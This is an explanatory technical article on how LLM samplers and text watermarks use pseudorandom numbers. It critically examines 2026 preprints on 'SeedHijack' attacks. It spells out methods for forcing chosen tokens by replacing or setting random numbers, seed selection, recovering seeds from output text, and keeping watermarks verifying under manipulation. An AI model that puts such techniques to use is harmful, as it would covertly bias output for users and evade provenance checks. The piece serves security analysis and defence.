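# Biasing a language model's output through its sampling randomness while its watermark still verifies

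## How a model draws a word and how a watermark is read

A large language model writes text one random draw at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, uses pseudorandom numbers to pick one. A deterministic program computes these numbers, but they look random to anyone who does not know its starting point. Many text watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that let a detector recognise machine-written text, also use pseudorandom numbers. Someone who can predict, select or replace these numbers may be able to shift what a model writes without changing the model or the prompt. The watermark may still verify, because the detector measures a statistical pattern rather than the text's meaning.

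In the spring of 2026, *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* described an attack on the sampler's random number generator, and *Blind PRNG Hijacking* extended the idea to watermarked text. How far these claims hold depends on the details of how the model draws a word and how the watermark works, two mechanisms that are easy to confuse.

### From a context to a list of probabilities

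Language models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A tokenizer might split "Hello, world!" into four tokens: the two words, the comma and the exclamation mark (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*). A model's vocabulary is the set of tokens it can produce. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens in Meta's LLaMA series and 50,257 in OpenAI's GPT-2.

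For each position in the text, the network outputs a score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. These probabilities form the next-token distribution.

Suppose a model is writing a credit report and has reached the words "The outlook for the issuer is ...", where the issuer is the company or government that sold the bonds. The model gives "stable" a probability of 0.50, "negative" 0.30 and "positive" 0.20. A real distribution would spread some probability over thousands of other tokens, but using three words makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

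A language model outputs a probability distribution over all possible next words. Choosing a word is a separate operation, in which the code reshapes the distribution and then draws once from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against describing the model as predicting the best next word.

Temperature is the most common way to reshape the distribution. The code divides every score by a number T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.5 the example becomes "stable" 0.658, "negative" 0.237 and "positive" 0.105. At T = 2 it flattens to 0.415, 0.322 and 0.263. As T goes to zero, the probability of "stable" approaches 1, and in the limit the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). The output then does not depend on the random numbers, so an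 attacker who controls them cannot change it.

Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. At the usual settings of 0.9 to 0.95, all three words in the example survive. At p = 0.75, only "stable" and "negative" do, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, and no random number can then produce "positive". Aboulalaâ explains that services truncate because one bad token can spoil everything after it. If the implausible tail holds 3 percent of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one implausible token, and every chosen token becomes part of the context for the next. A token chosen by a biased draw influences later tokens in the same way.

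### Two ways to make the draw

Inverse-transform sampling, the easier method to picture, lays the words end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each on a stretch as long as its probability. The sampler then takes one random number u, at least 0 and less than 1, and outputs the word whose stretch contains it. With the words in the order "negative", "stable", "positive", the stretches run from 0 to 0.30, from 0.30 to 0.80 and from 0.80 to 1, so u = 0.55 gives "stable" and u = 0.85 gives "positive". Aboulalaâ compares u to a dart thrown at the line. The model fixes the lengths before u is drawn, and u carries no information about language.

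The order of the words does not affect their probabilities, but it does determine which word a given u produces. Samplers often keep the tokens in descending order of probability after applying top-p, which requires sorting them. In that order, "stable" runs from 0 to 0.50 and "negative" from 0.50 to 0.80, so the same u = 0.55 now gives "negative". Working out the word therefore requires the distribution and the order of the words as well as u.

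Gumbel-max sampling reaches the same probabilities by another route. The sampler adds an independent amount of random noise to every token's score and outputs the token with the largest sum. The noise has to follow a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, which the code obtains from an ordinary uniform random number U as −ln(−ln U). The logarithm of a token's probability can stand in for its score, because the two differ only by a constant that is the same for all tokens. One possible draw in the running example looks like this:

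| Word | Probability | ln(probability) | U | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.74 |
| negative | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| positive | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 | −0.77 |

"Negative" wins here, although "stable" is more likely. Over many fresh draws, "negative" would win 30 percent of the time. This is because the token with the largest noisy score is always the one with the shortest waiting time, where a token's waiting time is −ln U divided by its probability. These waiting times are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance that a given one is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the token probabilities, which sum to 1, so each token wins with exactly its own probability.

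Graphics processors favour this method because it needs no sorting and no running totals: every token gets its noise in one parallel pass, and a search for the maximum finishes the job. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, report that most modern inference engines use it. An inference engine is the server software that runs a model for its users, and vLLM is a widely used open-source one. The code in vLLM's *topk topp sampler* divides each probability by an exponentially distributed random number and takes the largest result, which is the race in a slightly different form. The method is not universal, though. *FlashSampling* (2026) points out that FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for graphics processors, handles top-k and top-p by rejection sampling instead, where the code proposes a token and either accepts it or tries again. (Top-k keeps a fixed number of the likeliest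 tokens.)

The two methods pose different problems for an attacker. Inverse-transform sampling uses one random number per output token, while Gumbel-max uses one for every vocabulary entry at each token. With Gumbel-max, a 500-token answer from a model with a 32,000-token vocabulary therefore takes 16 million random numbers, though one starting value can determine them all.

### Where the random numbers come from

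A pseudorandom generator is a program that keeps an internal state. On each call it computes an output from the state and then updates the state by a fixed rule. The seed is the value from which the generator computes its first state, so running it again from the same seed reproduces the same random stream. Karvonen and colleagues note that the sampling stage is deterministic once the seed is fixed; the scores can still vary between runs, because computers round slightly differently when they add numbers in a different order.

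FlashInfer's random number generator, Philox, computes its numbers from the seed and an offset, which marks a position in the stream. According to the documentation, the row a request occupies in the batch (the group of requests processed together) also affects the result. Two requests with the same seed and offset can therefore receive different random numbers if they are in different rows.

Ordinary random number generators are designed to be fast, and their output looks random by the usual statistical tests, but they aren't designed to hide their state from an observer who studies that output. The sampler attacked in *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* uses one such generator, MT19937 (the Mersenne Twister), and vLLM uses another, SplitMix64, when it samples on a CPU.

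A cryptographically secure generator meets a stricter standard. Someone who has seen any amount of its past output, but does not know the seed or the state, cannot predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing with any feasible amount of computing. The generator is still a deterministic program, so anyone who has the seed can compute all of its output.

A quantum random number generator has no seed. It is a hardware device that measures a physical process whose outcome quantum mechanics leaves undetermined. The device in *Seed Hijacking* is a card inside the computer that measures fluctuations of the electromagnetic vacuum with an optical detector and delivers 600 million bits a second. Its output passes the standard suite of statistical tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This is weak evidence for the device, since a good ordinary generator can also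 pass such tests, so the case for it depends on the physics of the source.

### The green-list watermark

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the watermark at the centre of the 2026 claims. It makes the model more likely to pick each token from a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, which changes with every token. The detector later counts how many of the text's tokens came from the parts chosen for them.

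1. The model computes its scores in the normal way.
2. The watermarking code feeds the preceding token and the watermark key into a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number and always returns the same number for the same input. The result seeds a pseudorandom generator.
3. With this generator the code splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
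4. The code adds a bonus δ (delta) to the score of every green token and applies the softmax.
5. The sampler draws the next token from the altered distribution.

In the simplest version, the hash takes only the preceding token and the rule is public. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' private mode adds the secret key, so outsiders cannot tell which tokens are green. Later variants hash a longer window of preceding tokens.

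A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's weight by e², about 7.4, before rescaling. If "positive" is green in the running example and the other two words are red, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.65, while "stable" falls to 0.22 and "negative" to 0.13. This is a large change for a single word, but the next context has a new list, in which "positive" may well be red.

The bonus has little effect where the model is nearly certain of the next word. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack". If a red word has probability 0.99 before the bonus and every other token is green, the model still writes that word 93 percent of the time at δ = 2. The evidence for this kind of watermark comes from places where several continuations are plausible, such as an outlook that could be stable, negative or positive.

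The detector needs the text, the tokenizer and the watermark key, but not the model. It recomputes the green list for every position from the preceding token and the key, and counts how many tokens are green. In a text that somebody wrote without the key, each token should be green with probability γ, so n tokens should contain about γn green ones. The z-score expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

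z = (green count − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

In a text of 2,000 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would produce 500 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 19.4. If 920 are green, the surplus is 420 and z = 420 / 19.4 = 21.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest declaring a watermark when z exceeds 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. A text of this length needs 578 green tokens to exceed that threshold. This one has 342 more than that, so it could lose many green tokens and still be identified as watermarked.

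Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, derive an approximation for the share of green tokens a watermark should produce when the vocabulary is large. If the green list holds close to a share γ of the probability at each step, the bonus raises the expected green share to γe^δ / (1 + γ(e^δ − 1)), which is 71 percent for γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. This figure is better treated as a ceiling, because real text contains many near-certain tokens, and the bonus has less effect when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 to generate texts of 200 tokens from the openings of news-like web pages. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 176 given by the formula. At a threshold of z = 4, they detected 98.4 percent of the texts. Most of the misses were texts with little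 uncertainty, typically passages where the model was reciting something it had memorised.

The z-score also assumes that every token is an independent trial, but repetition in real text weakens that assumption. A repeated pair of tokens always gets the same green list, so a stock phrase that happens to be green adds to the green count every time it appears.

### Other families of watermark

In *MARKMYWORDS*, Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) sort watermarks by what the pseudorandom numbers depend on and how the code uses them to pick a token. In the scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the numbers depend on the key and the recent text. Unigram (Zhao, Wang and Li) drops the text and uses one green list, fixed by the key, for every position in every document. This makes the mark harder to remove, since changing one word no longer changes the list for the next. But under a given key, a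 word such as "negative" is either always green or always red, so the watermark always favours or disfavours it. A changing list would even out this bias over many contexts.

Both schemes distort the model's output by design, and many researchers would rather have a watermark that does not. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, call a watermark distortion-free if, averaged over the random choices that the key stands for, each token comes out with exactly its original probability. (The guarantee covers one token at a time. Over a whole text it can fail when the same context recurs, because the same pseudorandom numbers then recur with it.)

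DiPmark, by Wu and colleagues, reaches this goal with something close to a green list. It uses the key and the context to put the vocabulary in a pseudorandom order, then shifts probability towards one end of that order in such a way that the shifts cancel on average. A simple rule of this type discards the first half of the probability in that order and doubles the second half. With the order "negative", "stable", "positive", the probabilities in the example become 0, 0.60 and 0.40. With the order reversed, "negative" gets 0.60, "stable" 0.40 and "positive" 0. The average of the two is 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, the original distribution. In any single context, however, the distribution changes severely, and the sampler still has to draw from the changed distribution.

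The Gumbel-max watermark, which Scott Aaronson proposed, replaces the noise in Gumbel-max sampling with keyed numbers and leaves the distribution unchanged. For every token v in the vocabulary, the code computes a number R between 0 and 1 from the key, the recent context and v itself. It then outputs the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. This is the same procedure as before, with R in place of U. If the key yields 0.35 for "stable", 0.70 for "negative" and 0.65 for "positive", the powers are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.12, so "negative" is output, as in the table above.

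The detector works because chosen tokens tend to have high values of R. A chosen token with probability 0.30 has an average R of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a token picked without the key. For a nearly certain token, the average is barely above 0.5, so predictable text provides little evidence of this watermark too. Sander and colleagues give the standard score as the sum of −ln(1 − R) over the tokens of the text. Unwatermarked text scores an average of 1 per token, while "negative" in the example scores 1.20.

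A distortion-free watermark preserves the model's probabilities, such as the 0.30 in this example, only across many keys. Under a single key in this context, "negative" has a probability of 1 and the other two words have none. The same prompt with the same key always yields the same text, which users find dull and which can trap a model in loops. TextSeal, a system from Meta, restores some variety by switching at random between two keys. SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models, uses keyed values to run a knockout tournament among tokens. The tournament reshapes the distribution in several layers but leaves the outcome partly random.

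Researchers disagree about which family works best. Piet and colleagues found the green-list scheme the easiest to detect at a given text quality, with detection taking a median of 60 tokens at low temperatures. Sander and colleagues rank Gumbel-max above the green list, SynthID-Text and DiPmark on the trade-off between quality and detectability. However, their own work builds on Gumbel-max, and the large comparison they cite shares several authors with their paper.

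### The random stream and the watermark key

At every step, a watermarked model can use both a random stream, which the sampler consumes, and pseudorandom choices, which the watermark key determines. The detector recomputes only the pseudorandom choices. How much each input affects the choice of word depends on the scheme.

| Watermark | What the key determines at a step | What the sampler's random stream determines |
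|---|---|---|
| Green list | which tokens receive the bonus | the draw from the altered distribution |
| Unigram | the same, with one list for all steps | the draw from the altered distribution |
| DiPmark | the order along which probability shifts | the draw from the shifted distribution |
| SynthID-Text | the tournament values | the chance that remains after the tournament |
| Gumbel-max, one key | the noise, and so the token | nothing |
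| TextSeal | the noise under each of two keys | which of the two keys applies |

In a green-list scheme, the key shifts the boundaries between words on the line, and the random stream supplies u, the point on the line that selects the word. When "positive" is green, "negative" runs from 0 to 0.13, "stable" from 0.13 to 0.35 and "positive" from 0.35 to 1. The value u = 0.55, which gave "stable" without the watermark, now gives "positive", and u = 0.20 gives "stable". Swapping one u for the other changes the word but not the green list that the detector computes for that position. A single-key Gumbel-max watermark has no separate u to swap. Its keyed numbers determine the word, so anyone who overwrites them during generation also breaks their match with the numbers the detector computes from the key.

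## Predicting the randomness and selecting among outputs

An adversary can exploit a language model's randomness in several ways that require very different access. The table lists five powers, starting with the one that interferes least with the system.

| Power | What it requires | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random stream | the seed and the current position in the stream, or the generator's internal state; also the model's probabilities, to turn numbers into words | a user, if the seed is public or easy to guess; the provider; an insider |
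| Selecting seeds | the chance to generate several outputs and keep one | any user who can ask again; the provider; an insider |
| Setting the stream | write access to the generator or to the numbers it returns | the provider; an insider; the supplier of a compromised component |
| Reweighting probabilities | control of code that runs between the model and the draw | the provider; an insider; the supplier of a compromised component |
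| Knowing or choosing the watermark key | the secret key, or a say in which key the system uses | the provider; an insider who manages keys; the supplier of the code that generates them |

The provider is the company that runs the model, and an insider is someone who works there. A supplier can do harm from outside, because every inference engine depends on third-party software libraries. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* describes a hypothetical malicious change to a library such as NumPy or PyTorch, which package managers would deliver to everyone who installs that library. Both 2026 preprints cite SolarWinds and xz Utils, where attackers hid malicious code in software that many organisations trusted. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who has taken over an inference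 server. Such an attacker could predict or set the stream, select among outputs and reweight the probabilities.

A provider who wants a biased credit report has simpler tools, such as a hidden instruction in the prompt. Tampering with the randomness makes sense mainly where somebody checks the weights, the prompt and the watermark but not the random number generator. An attacker can also combine the powers. In *Blind PRNG Hijacking*, the aware attacker reweights probabilities and knows the watermark key, while the blind attacker only reweights.

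### Prediction needs something to choose

If someone knows that the next random number will be u = 0.85, they can predict that the outlook in the running example will be "positive", given the word order "negative", "stable", "positive". Knowing this doesn't change the output, and over many reports the word still appears 20 percent of the time. The predictor can bias the output only if they can also choose when to make the request, what prompt to use, or which output to use.

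The simplest method is to time the request. If several users share one random stream and the next four numbers are 0.12, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.85, someone who lets three other requests go first gets "positive". The average wait for a suitable number is five draws. The generator works as designed, and an auditor who examined the stream would find nothing wrong.

The predictor can also choose among prompts. If the next number is 0.79, the original prompt gives "stable", whose stretch ends at 0.80. A slightly different wording that raises the probability of "positive" from 0.20 to 0.22 moves the boundary to 0.78, and the same number now gives "positive". In a longer text, a new wording changes the distribution at every later step, so the predictor can try many harmless wordings in private and submit the one that produces the output they want.

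Someone who can discard outputs doesn't need to predict the randomness, because they can read each text and decide whether to keep it. Prediction lets them do the trial runs on a private copy of the model instead. This takes fewer requests to the provider and makes the selection harder to notice, because the provider logs only one request and one answer.

Such predictions are most reliable for short passages. When Karvonen and colleagues gave two installations of a model the same seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched, and rounding differences explained the rest. However, they compared the installations one token at a time, always using the first installation's actual output as context. A predictor doesn't have that output, so one wrong token changes the context for every later token. If 2 percent of tokens differed independently, a prediction would be right for a whole 20-token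 sentence 67 percent of the time, but for a whole 500-token report only 0.004 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without any random draws (greedy decoding) and still produced 80 different texts.

The predictor also needs the model's probabilities, which an outsider can compute only if the model's weights are public.

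### Keeping one output out of several

Seed selection, also called grinding, avoids these difficulties. The adversary generates several outputs from different seeds and keeps the one they prefer. Rounding differences don't matter because the adversary chooses among finished texts. A user can do the same thing without seeing the seeds, by pressing "regenerate" until they like the answer.

In the running example, a single draw fails to produce "positive" with probability 0.8, so the chance of at least one "positive" in n independent draws is 1 − 0.8^n. That chance is 20 percent with one draw, 83 percent with eight, and above 99 percent with 21.

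| Tries | Chance of at least one "positive" | Upper bound on the divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 83% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 97% | 1.84 |

The last column gives a limit on how far selection can move the output from what the model would normally produce. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an output's probability, averaged over the outputs the adversary keeps. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

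The limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose the adversary ranks all possible outputs and keeps the highest-ranked of n. Let x be the share of normal outputs that rank below a given one. For a single normal output, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, large values are more common, and the density of x is n·x^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the outputs that the adversary keeps gives

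ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is the exact divergence if no two outputs tie in the ranking, and ties make it smaller. In the credit report only one word matters, so all texts with "positive" rank equally. Selecting from eight tries then changes the probabilities to 0.83 for "positive", 0.10 for "stable" and 0.06 for "negative". The divergence is 0.92 nats, below the limit of 1.20.

The divergence also measures how much evidence of selection each report gives a tester who knows the model's true probabilities and suspects exactly this preference. One report gives 0.92 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1 that someone selected it. That is too little to accuse anybody, but ten independent reports of the same kind typically give odds of about 10,000 to 1.

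Doubling the number of tries doubles the computation but raises the limit by less than 0.7 nats. Selecting among n outputs also can't make any particular text more than n times as likely as before. A sentence that the model produces once in a million attempts will appear at most eight times in a million after selection from eight. Seed selection can therefore favour text that the model produces fairly often, but forcing a chosen sentence requires control over the draw itself.

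Selecting among outputs also works much better on one decisive word than on the general vocabulary of a text. Suppose a report has 20 places where a word from the target set could appear, each independently with a probability of 0.20. An ordinary report contains 4 such words on average. The best of eight reports contains about 6.6, which is 33 percent of the places, and even the best of 100 contains only about 8.9. Eight tries raise the chance of getting the single word "positive" from 20 to 83 percent.

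Watermarking does not prevent this selection. In a green-list scheme, all eight candidates come out of the normal watermarking process, so the one the adversary keeps carries the same kind of watermark as any other output. The single-key Gumbel-max watermark returns the same text for the same prompt, so the adversary has to vary the prompt to get different candidates. A provider that must commit to a seed before it sees the request cannot select among outputs.

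### How much a text reveals about the generator

An outsider's ability to predict depends on how easily they can work out the random stream, and *Seed Hijacking* stresses that the Mersenne Twister is weak here. The generator's state is 624 32-bit numbers, and 19,937 of those 19,968 bits affect the output. Each output is a reversible scrambling of one of these numbers, so anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs in full can undo the scrambling, rebuild the state and compute every later output.

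A reader of the text doesn't see the outputs, though. With inverse-transform sampling, a token reveals only which stretch of the line u fell into. "Stable" shows that u fell within a stretch of length 0.50, which is one bit of information. In general, a token with probability p reveals −log2 p bits, so "negative" reveals 1.7 bits and "positive" 2.3, and the average for this distribution is 1.5. A token with probability 0.99 reveals about 0.014 bits, and ordinary text contains many such tokens.

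At an average of one bit per token, collecting 19,937 bits takes a minimum of about 20,000 tokens, or 40 answers of 500 tokens each. The observer also needs to know the probabilities at every step and where each draw came in the stream, including those used for other users' requests.

The mathematics also becomes harder. With complete outputs, a computer can quickly solve a set of linear equations for the binary digits of the state. A token shows only which stretch of the line u fell in, and this often fixes none of u's binary digits. If "stable" runs from 0 to 0.50, the first digit of u is 0, but if it runs from 0.30 to 0.80, the first digit could be 0 or 1. With Gumbel-max sampling, the token shows only which of perhaps 32,000 noisy scores was the largest, which again gives at most −log2 p bits of information.

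In the *Seed Hijacking* experiments, the attack code ran inside the same program as the model and read the state directly from the generator's memory. None of the experiments tried to recover the state from text. The figure of 624 outputs is correct for the Mersenne Twister, but it doesn't show that someone who reads a chatbot's answers can predict the next one.

A short seed has far fewer possible values than the generator's full state. PyTorch's implementation of the Mersenne Twister computes all 624 numbers in the state from the lowest 32 bits of the seed, so a freshly seeded generator can produce at most 2^32 different streams, about 4.3 billion. An observer who has the same model and knows that the text starts at the beginning of the stream could in principle test every seed against the text. A wrong seed has a 50% chance of reproducing a token of probability 0.50. After 32 such tokens,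 about one wrong seed would still fit on average, and after 42 the chance that any remained would be about one in a thousand. Two or three sentences can therefore be enough to identify a seed. If a program had instead filled the state with true randomness, the same sentences would reveal only a tiny part of it.

Recovering a random 64-bit seed takes about twice as much text as recovering a 32-bit one, but more than four billion times as many trials. The extra length helps only if the seed is random. PyTorch's own function for choosing a fresh seed takes it from the operating system's random device or from the current time. llama.cpp, an engine popular on personal computers, uses a 32-bit seed in its sampling code (*llama sampler*) and falls back on the system clock if the machine has no true random device. Anyone who can guess when the program read the clock can guess a seed taken from it.

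### Which generators the software actually uses

According to *Seed Hijacking*, the Mersenne Twister is the default generator in PyTorch, Hugging Face's Transformers library, vLLM and Nvidia's inference engine, TensorRT-LLM. The preprint cites no documentation for this claim, and the projects' documentation contradicts much of it.

PyTorch, which much of this software runs on, uses the Mersenne Twister to generate random numbers on CPUs. On Nvidia GPUs, according to PyTorch's *Generator* page, it uses Philox with a 64-bit seed and an offset. Transformers runs on PyTorch and gets its random numbers from the same generators. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) name Philox as PyTorch's default in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, which *Seed Hijacking* cites as the work it extends.

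On a CPU, vLLM uses SplitMix64. On a graphics processor, it uses Philox when it gets its noise from PyTorch, and FlashInfer also uses Philox. The claim is therefore true for PyTorch and Transformers on a CPU, but false for both on the graphics processors that run most large models. For current versions of vLLM, it is false on either kind of hardware. The preprint gives no evidence about TensorRT-LLM.

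This error matters for prediction because the method that rebuilds a generator's state from 624 outputs doesn't apply to Philox. Philox produces each number by encrypting a counter, so the number depends only on the seed and the position in the stream, and there is no large state to rebuild. Philox's designers deliberately weakened the cipher for speed, as Dahiya and colleagues note. The error matters much less for the attack that *Seed Hijacking* tested, which replaces the numbers on their way to the sampler and would work with any generator.

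The default seed is a bigger weakness than the type of generator. The older V0 engine of vLLM left the seed unset, so every run gave different results. In the newer V1 engine, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the seed is 0 unless the operator picks another, and the operator can't leave it unset. The developers made this change because a large model often runs as several cooperating processes, and some methods of speeding up generation require all of them to draw the same tokens. The proposal that introduced the change included a warning that the first few outputs could now be the same each time the program starts.

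On a server with the default setting, the random stream is therefore public. An outsider still doesn't know which part of it a given request will receive, because this depends on how many steps the server has taken and how it has grouped the requests. For the same reason, vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default.

The position in the random stream is a weaker secret than a random seed. A server that takes 1,000 steps a second completes 86 million in a day. If each step advanced the stream by the same amount, an attacker would face about 26 bits of uncertainty about the position, plus a few more for the request's row in the batch. Nobody designed this uncertainty as a protection, and it disappears on a server that has just started and has little traffic.

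Users can also send a seed with a request. vLLM then gives the request its own generator, so other traffic no longer affects its position in the stream. The user knows the seed and can try different seeds in turn, which is the simplest form of seed selection.

### Two precedents

The best-known predictable generator comes from cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues recount how the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed to include a generator called Dual EC in an official standard, which appeared in draft in 2004. By 2005, researchers had questioned the generator's soundness, and they later suspected a back door that would let whoever had chosen its constants work out its internal state from a small amount of output. The security company RSA nevertheless made it the default in its BSAFE library. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed Bullrun, an NSA programme that aimed to secretly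 weaken encryption standards.

Dual EC shows that a supplier with enough influence can put a compromised generator into widely used software and keep it there for years. But prediction was far more useful there than in text generation, because encryption software draws its secret keys from the generator, so someone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The words of a credit report aren't secret, so predicting them gains nothing by itself.

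Dahiya and colleagues demonstrated an attack on randomised smoothing that works by altering its random numbers. Randomised smoothing is a method for certifying that small changes to an image won't fool a classifier. It adds random noise to the image thousands of times, counts how often the classifier gives each answer, and uses the counts to compute a radius. No change smaller than this radius should alter the result. The calculation is valid only if the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

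The researchers modified PCG64, NumPy's default random number generator, to produce skewed noise. They then certified 500 test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. In the most extreme case, the certified radius was 81 times as large as with noise from the unmodified generator, so the classifier looked far more robust than it was.

The paper also reports that such attacks are hard to detect, but the strongest evidence comes from milder versions. The version that reached a factor of 81 made all the noise positive and inflated the radius by at least half for 28 percent of the images. It failed the simplest randomness test, a count of ones and zeros, in all 1,000 runs on samples of a million bits. A milder version, which flipped the sign of only some of the negative numbers, reached a factor of at most 18 and inflated the radius by at least half for 9 percent of the images. It passed the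 count in 299 of the 1,000 runs, and its pass rate fell markedly only when the samples were longer than 100,000 bits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends a minimum of 100 bits for this test.

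## Setting the draw versus changing the probabilities

Predicting the random stream and choosing among finished outputs both leave the sampler unchanged. An adversary whose code runs inside the inference engine can interfere with sampling, either by replacing the random number with one that selects the word they want or by changing the words' probabilities and letting the draw go ahead as usual. The 2026 preprints call both methods SeedHijack.

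*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* uses the name SeedHijack for replacing the random number. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* uses the same name for multiplying the probabilities of chosen words, which is reweighting. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) apply reweighting to credit assessments and investment advice in *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory*. Ziyang You is an author of all three preprints. Because the two methods share a name, their results are easy to confuse. The success rate of nearly 100 percent comes from replacing the random number, while the findings about watermarks come from reweighting.

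### Replacing the random number

In the running example, "negative" runs from 0 to 0.30 on the line, "stable" from 0.30 to 0.80 and "positive" from 0.80 to 1. Suppose the generator returns u = 0.55, which would give "stable". The adversary's code discards this number and returns 0.90, the midpoint of the stretch for "positive", so the sampler outputs "positive". To get "negative", the code would return 0.15. The general rule is

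u* = (total probability of the words before the target) + (half the target's probability).

The model's probabilities are still 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and a log of them would show nothing unusual.

The adversary needs to see the distribution that the sampler is about to use, after temperature and truncation, and to overwrite the random number. They don't need the model's weights or training data. But the distribution changes with every token, so their code has to run inside the engine throughout generation.

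*Seed Hijacking* also has the attacker recover the generator's internal state first, but the formula for u* doesn't use it.

### What the experiments tested

The researchers first tested the attack on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They used 20 prompts (news, code, dialogue and creative writing), three temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5, three top-p settings from 0.9 to 1, and three seeds, for a total of 540 trials. In each trial, they chose a string of tokens, the payload, and tried to make the model output it one token at a time. A trial succeeded only if every token matched, which happened in 538 trials (99.6 percent).

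The preprint then reports 180 trials on each of four newer models, all 720 of which succeeded. Two were Qwen2-Instruct models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The other two were DeepSeek-R1 models of similar sizes, trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. The preprint counts both kinds of training as alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend.

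A rate near 100 percent follows from the definition of inverse-transform sampling, because a number inside the stretch for "positive" always produces "positive". The trials confirm that the attack code does this arithmetic correctly. They provide little evidence about real deployments, where it is still unknown whether an attacker could get such code into a company's inference engine and whether anyone would notice.

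The preprint attributes the two failures to target tokens with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. The 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so a stretch narrower than this may contain no number that the computer can represent. According to the appendix, however, the researchers targeted only tokens with probabilities above 10⁻⁷.

The explanation is also hard to reconcile with one failure at top-p 0.9. The tokens that this setting removes, together with the least likely token it keeps, hold at least 0.1 of the probability. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, and no removed token is more likely than the least likely kept token. That kept token therefore has a probability of at least 0.1/50,257, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 17 times the limit. Truncation may have removed the target, but the rule in the appendix should have excluded such a target too.

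The results across the three seeds are also puzzling. If the attack replaces every number that the sampler uses, the seed doesn't affect the payload, and the three runs for a prompt should succeed or fail together. Yet each failure was the only one among the 60 trials at its setting, so the other two runs for that prompt succeeded. Something else must have varied between the runs, such as rounding or the text before the payload, and the preprint doesn't say what. If nothing else important varied, the benchmark contains 180 distinct trials rather than 540.

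The choice of targets matters more than the two failures, because the researchers excluded tokens with negligible probability. The success rate therefore applies only to tokens that the sampler could have produced anyway. The preprint doesn't report the payloads, their lengths or how many candidates the rule excluded. It also reports that top-k truncation and entropy-based sampling made no difference, but its detailed results cover only changes in temperature and top-p.

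### Samplers that use many random numbers

The formula for u* assumes that one random number determines each token, but Gumbel-max sampling draws a separate number, U, for every candidate token. In the earlier Gumbel-max example, U was 0.35 for "stable", 0.70 for "negative" and 0.65 for "positive", and the sampler picked "negative". An adversary who raises the U for "positive" above 0.79 makes the sampler pick "positive" instead.

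An attacker doesn't need to know the exact probabilities, only which entry in the list of random numbers belongs to "positive". Setting that entry's U very close to 1 produces enough noise for "positive" to outscore almost any other token. Gumbel-max sampling therefore doesn't prevent the attack, but it does defeat code that returns a single crafted number.

The experiments used PyTorch and Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Karvonen and colleagues name as an example of inverse-transform sampling. But Transformers uses PyTorch's multinomial function for the draw. According to a post in the PyTorch forum thread *Strange behavior with torch.multinomial and seeding of the random generator*, this function divides the probabilities by exponential random numbers, the variant of Gumbel-max sampling that vLLM also uses.

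PyTorch's *Replacement is irrelevant for 1-sample multinomial (#86342)*, a change to the library's code, extended a faster method for single draws to CPUs and noted that the code for Nvidia's graphics processors already had it. The experiments ran on an Nvidia card, so the attack described in the preprint seems to need either a custom sampler or a change to the sampling function as well as to the random numbers.

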